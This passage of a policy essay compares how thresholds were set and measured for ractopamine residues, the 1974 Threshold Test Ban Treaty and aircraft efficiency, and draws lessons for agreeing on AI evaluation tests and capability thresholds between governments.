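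If residues at the Codex limit made one consumer in ten million ill, a country could decide that this was too many and set a stricter limit. But it would have trouble defending that decision if it let its own farmers use a similar additive that made one in a million ill.

This arrangement lets governments share evidence and keep different thresholds, but it also encourages them to dispute the evidence. An importer that simply dislikes growth promoters has a much better case at the WTO if it can argue that the safety data are inadequate than if it admits its dislike. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the vote a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier for exporters to challenge other countries' bans.

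Both sides claimed to be defending science. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) counted the vote among actions that "affirmed the importance of science", while the EU cited its own scientists. But Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that European ministers responded in October by stressing that the EU prohibits growth promoters as a class, along with meat from animals treated with them. That ban goes beyond doubts about the ractopamine data, so better data alone might not have changed the EU's policy.

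At least three explanations fit the outcome. Exporters wanted open markets, and European farmers didn't want to compete with cheaper meat. European scientists may have had good reasons to doubt the data. European consumers may have objected to growth promoters for reasons that no residue test can address. The vote doesn't show which of these mattered most, and all three could have contributed.

Separate levels of protection were possible because the EU could stop treated meat at the border. Border checks can't stop sulphur pollution or cyberattacks. Government A can keep B's AI model off its market, but criminals elsewhere can still use the model to attack A's hospitals. The WTO's approach would therefore suit AI harms that arise where people use a product, such as bad medical advice, much better than harms that cross borders.

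### Nuclear tests: a number chosen overnight

The United States and the Soviet Union did things in nearly the opposite order. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not come into force until December 1990.

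According to a delegation member's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007), the negotiators left the threshold to the two leaders. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe in *The Politics of Verification* how the American figure rose. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, learned overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

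Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so measurement doesn't explain the choice of 150 kilotons. That limit had little effect on the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since the Soviets had a remote Arctic test site, while large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas. The treaty took effect only in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads. The United States used that time to test designs two to seven times above the limit.

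The governments planned to measure each other's tests mainly from the size of the seismic waves. This requires a correction for geology, because the hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves and an explosion of the same size looks bigger elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula based on Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to exchange data on past nuclear tests, including their true yields, so that each could measure the other's tests more accurately. But the exchange would happen only after they ratified the treaty, and American senators hesitated to approve it partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. As a result, the data didn't arrive until 1988.

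When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction implied by the data, to avoid missing a violation. If uncorrected readings from Kazakhstan were too high by a factor of 3.75, like the one from Alaska, half the correction would still leave yields too high by a factor of $\sqrt{3.75}\approx1.9$, because the scale is logarithmic. A legal test of 100 kilotons would then look like one of 194. From 1981, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best available correction, all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

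Random error made the argument worse. American officials described their measurements as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Some officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 could therefore really be as large as 300. But a government that tried to cheat with a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a one in 40 chance of the test appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit.

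Even a smaller violation was risky. If errors follow the usual bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 200-kiloton test would look legal about 20% of the time. By combining three independent seismic methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, scientists could have reduced the overall factor to

$$e^{(\ln 2)/\sqrt{3}}\approx1.5$$

The chance of a 200-kiloton test looking legal would then have fallen to about 8%. The United States never formally adopted such a combination, and policymakers kept hearing that the error was a factor of two.

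### The experiment of 1988

President Ronald Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion crushes the cable. The speed at which the cable gets shorter indicates the yield. Reagan's administration claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but it needs careful preparation because, at the relevant depth, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

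The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on better verification in November 1987, according to the FAS, a group of American scientists. In 1988 they held the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of one nuclear explosion in each country with scientists from both sides present. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX in Nevada.

The American instruments measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, a type of equipment American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, exactly as planned. American officials announced that the test was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

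They were probably right, since a reading of 163 is well within CORRTEX's stated error for a true yield of 140. But American officials had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating. A fair observer should have expected as much error as before, but this time both governments wanted to believe that nobody had broken the rules.

Both countries accepted new verification rules in June 1990, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiment led to ratification. The experiment also gave each side direct experience of measuring on the other's territory.

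Van der Vink and Paine offer a less flattering explanation, which is that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed any further limits on testing and used doubts about measurement to avoid negotiating a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because inspectors have to know about a test in advance to use it, so it can't detect secret tests under a complete ban. When members of Congress proposed in 1987 to put 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, the White House rejected the plan while also complaining that seismologists lacked Soviet data.

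Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, so he wasn't a neutral observer. But the behaviour he and van der Vink describe is hard to explain if the White House mainly wanted better measurements. The 1990 ratification also fits their view, because President George H. W. Bush's administration insisted on an undefined period of experience with the treaty before it would consider further limits.

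The end of the Cold War is a third explanation, and it may account for both the experiment and ratification. Governments that trusted each other more would have been more willing to admit foreign scientists and overlook a questionable reading. Improved relations and better measurement came at nearly the same time, so the treaty's history can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

The treaty had some effect before it was ratified. Both countries announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, and together they conducted about 500 tests between then and ratification. As far as the seismic evidence shows, they kept to the limit without an agreed way of measuring. They had already tested their next generation of large warheads and would have gained little from breaking it.

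### Does the order explain the outcomes?

These cases can disprove sweeping claims about the order of negotiations. Measuring first doesn't guarantee agreement on a threshold, because the ractopamine experts finished their first assessment eight years before a vote that split governments almost evenly. The nuclear treaty and the flat sulphur cut show that governments can adopt a limit without an agreed measure. But the cases were chosen because they differ, so they can't show how often measuring first helps.

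How much the parties stood to lose from each limit fits the outcomes at least as well as whether the measure came first. The aircraft limit required little that manufacturers weren't already doing, and the nuclear limit left both sides' main programmes intact. Both limits held, although only the aircraft limit followed an agreed measure. The ractopamine limit threatened valuable trade bans and stayed controversial. If ICAO had proposed a limit that closed the A380 and 747 production lines within a year, the limit might not have won unanimous agreement, even though the metric had in 2012.

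The number of parties and the voting rules differed too. Two leaders could settle on 150 kilotons in a few days. ICAO's committee reached a unanimous recommendation, which gave the reluctant Europeans and Americans a reason to compromise. Codex could adopt ractopamine limits by a simple majority, so supporters didn't have to win over the EU. The EU, one of the world's largest markets, refused to apply the limits.

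The measure also played a different role in each field. Countries used the sulphur measure to see that they shared a problem and, later, to find where cuts would do the most good. Aircraft negotiators disagreed about how ambitious to be, and the measure let them compromise on a number between their positions. On nuclear tests, a disputed measure hindered agreement by giving opponents of further limits a respectable reason to delay. The same could happen with AI. If B doesn't want to restrict its developer's models, it may find it easier to criticise the test than to admit that it wants the sales.

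All four fields had an advantage over AI because what they measured was fairly stable. Even so, two superpowers argued about bomb yields for 14 years, even though a bomb's yield doesn't depend on how seismologists measure it. An AI model's score does depend on how testers elicit its capabilities, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Aircraft also improve slowly. ICSA puts the average gain in fuel efficiency at about 1% a year, so aircraft became only about 4% more efficient in the 43 months between ICAO's agreement on a metric and its agreement on a limit. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow over the same period by a factor of

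$$2^{43/4}\approx1{,}700$$

ICAO's metric could still distinguish good aircraft from bad ones when ICAO chose a limit. An AI test agreed on 43 months before its threshold would probably be far too easy by the time the threshold was set.

AI testers have one advantage in that they can repeat and compare tests cheaply. The United States and the Soviet Union had to set off nuclear explosions to check each other's instruments. A and B could settle many measurement disputes within days by comparing code and transcripts, as the International Network's members did in their first pilot, if both had access to the model and wanted to know the answer.
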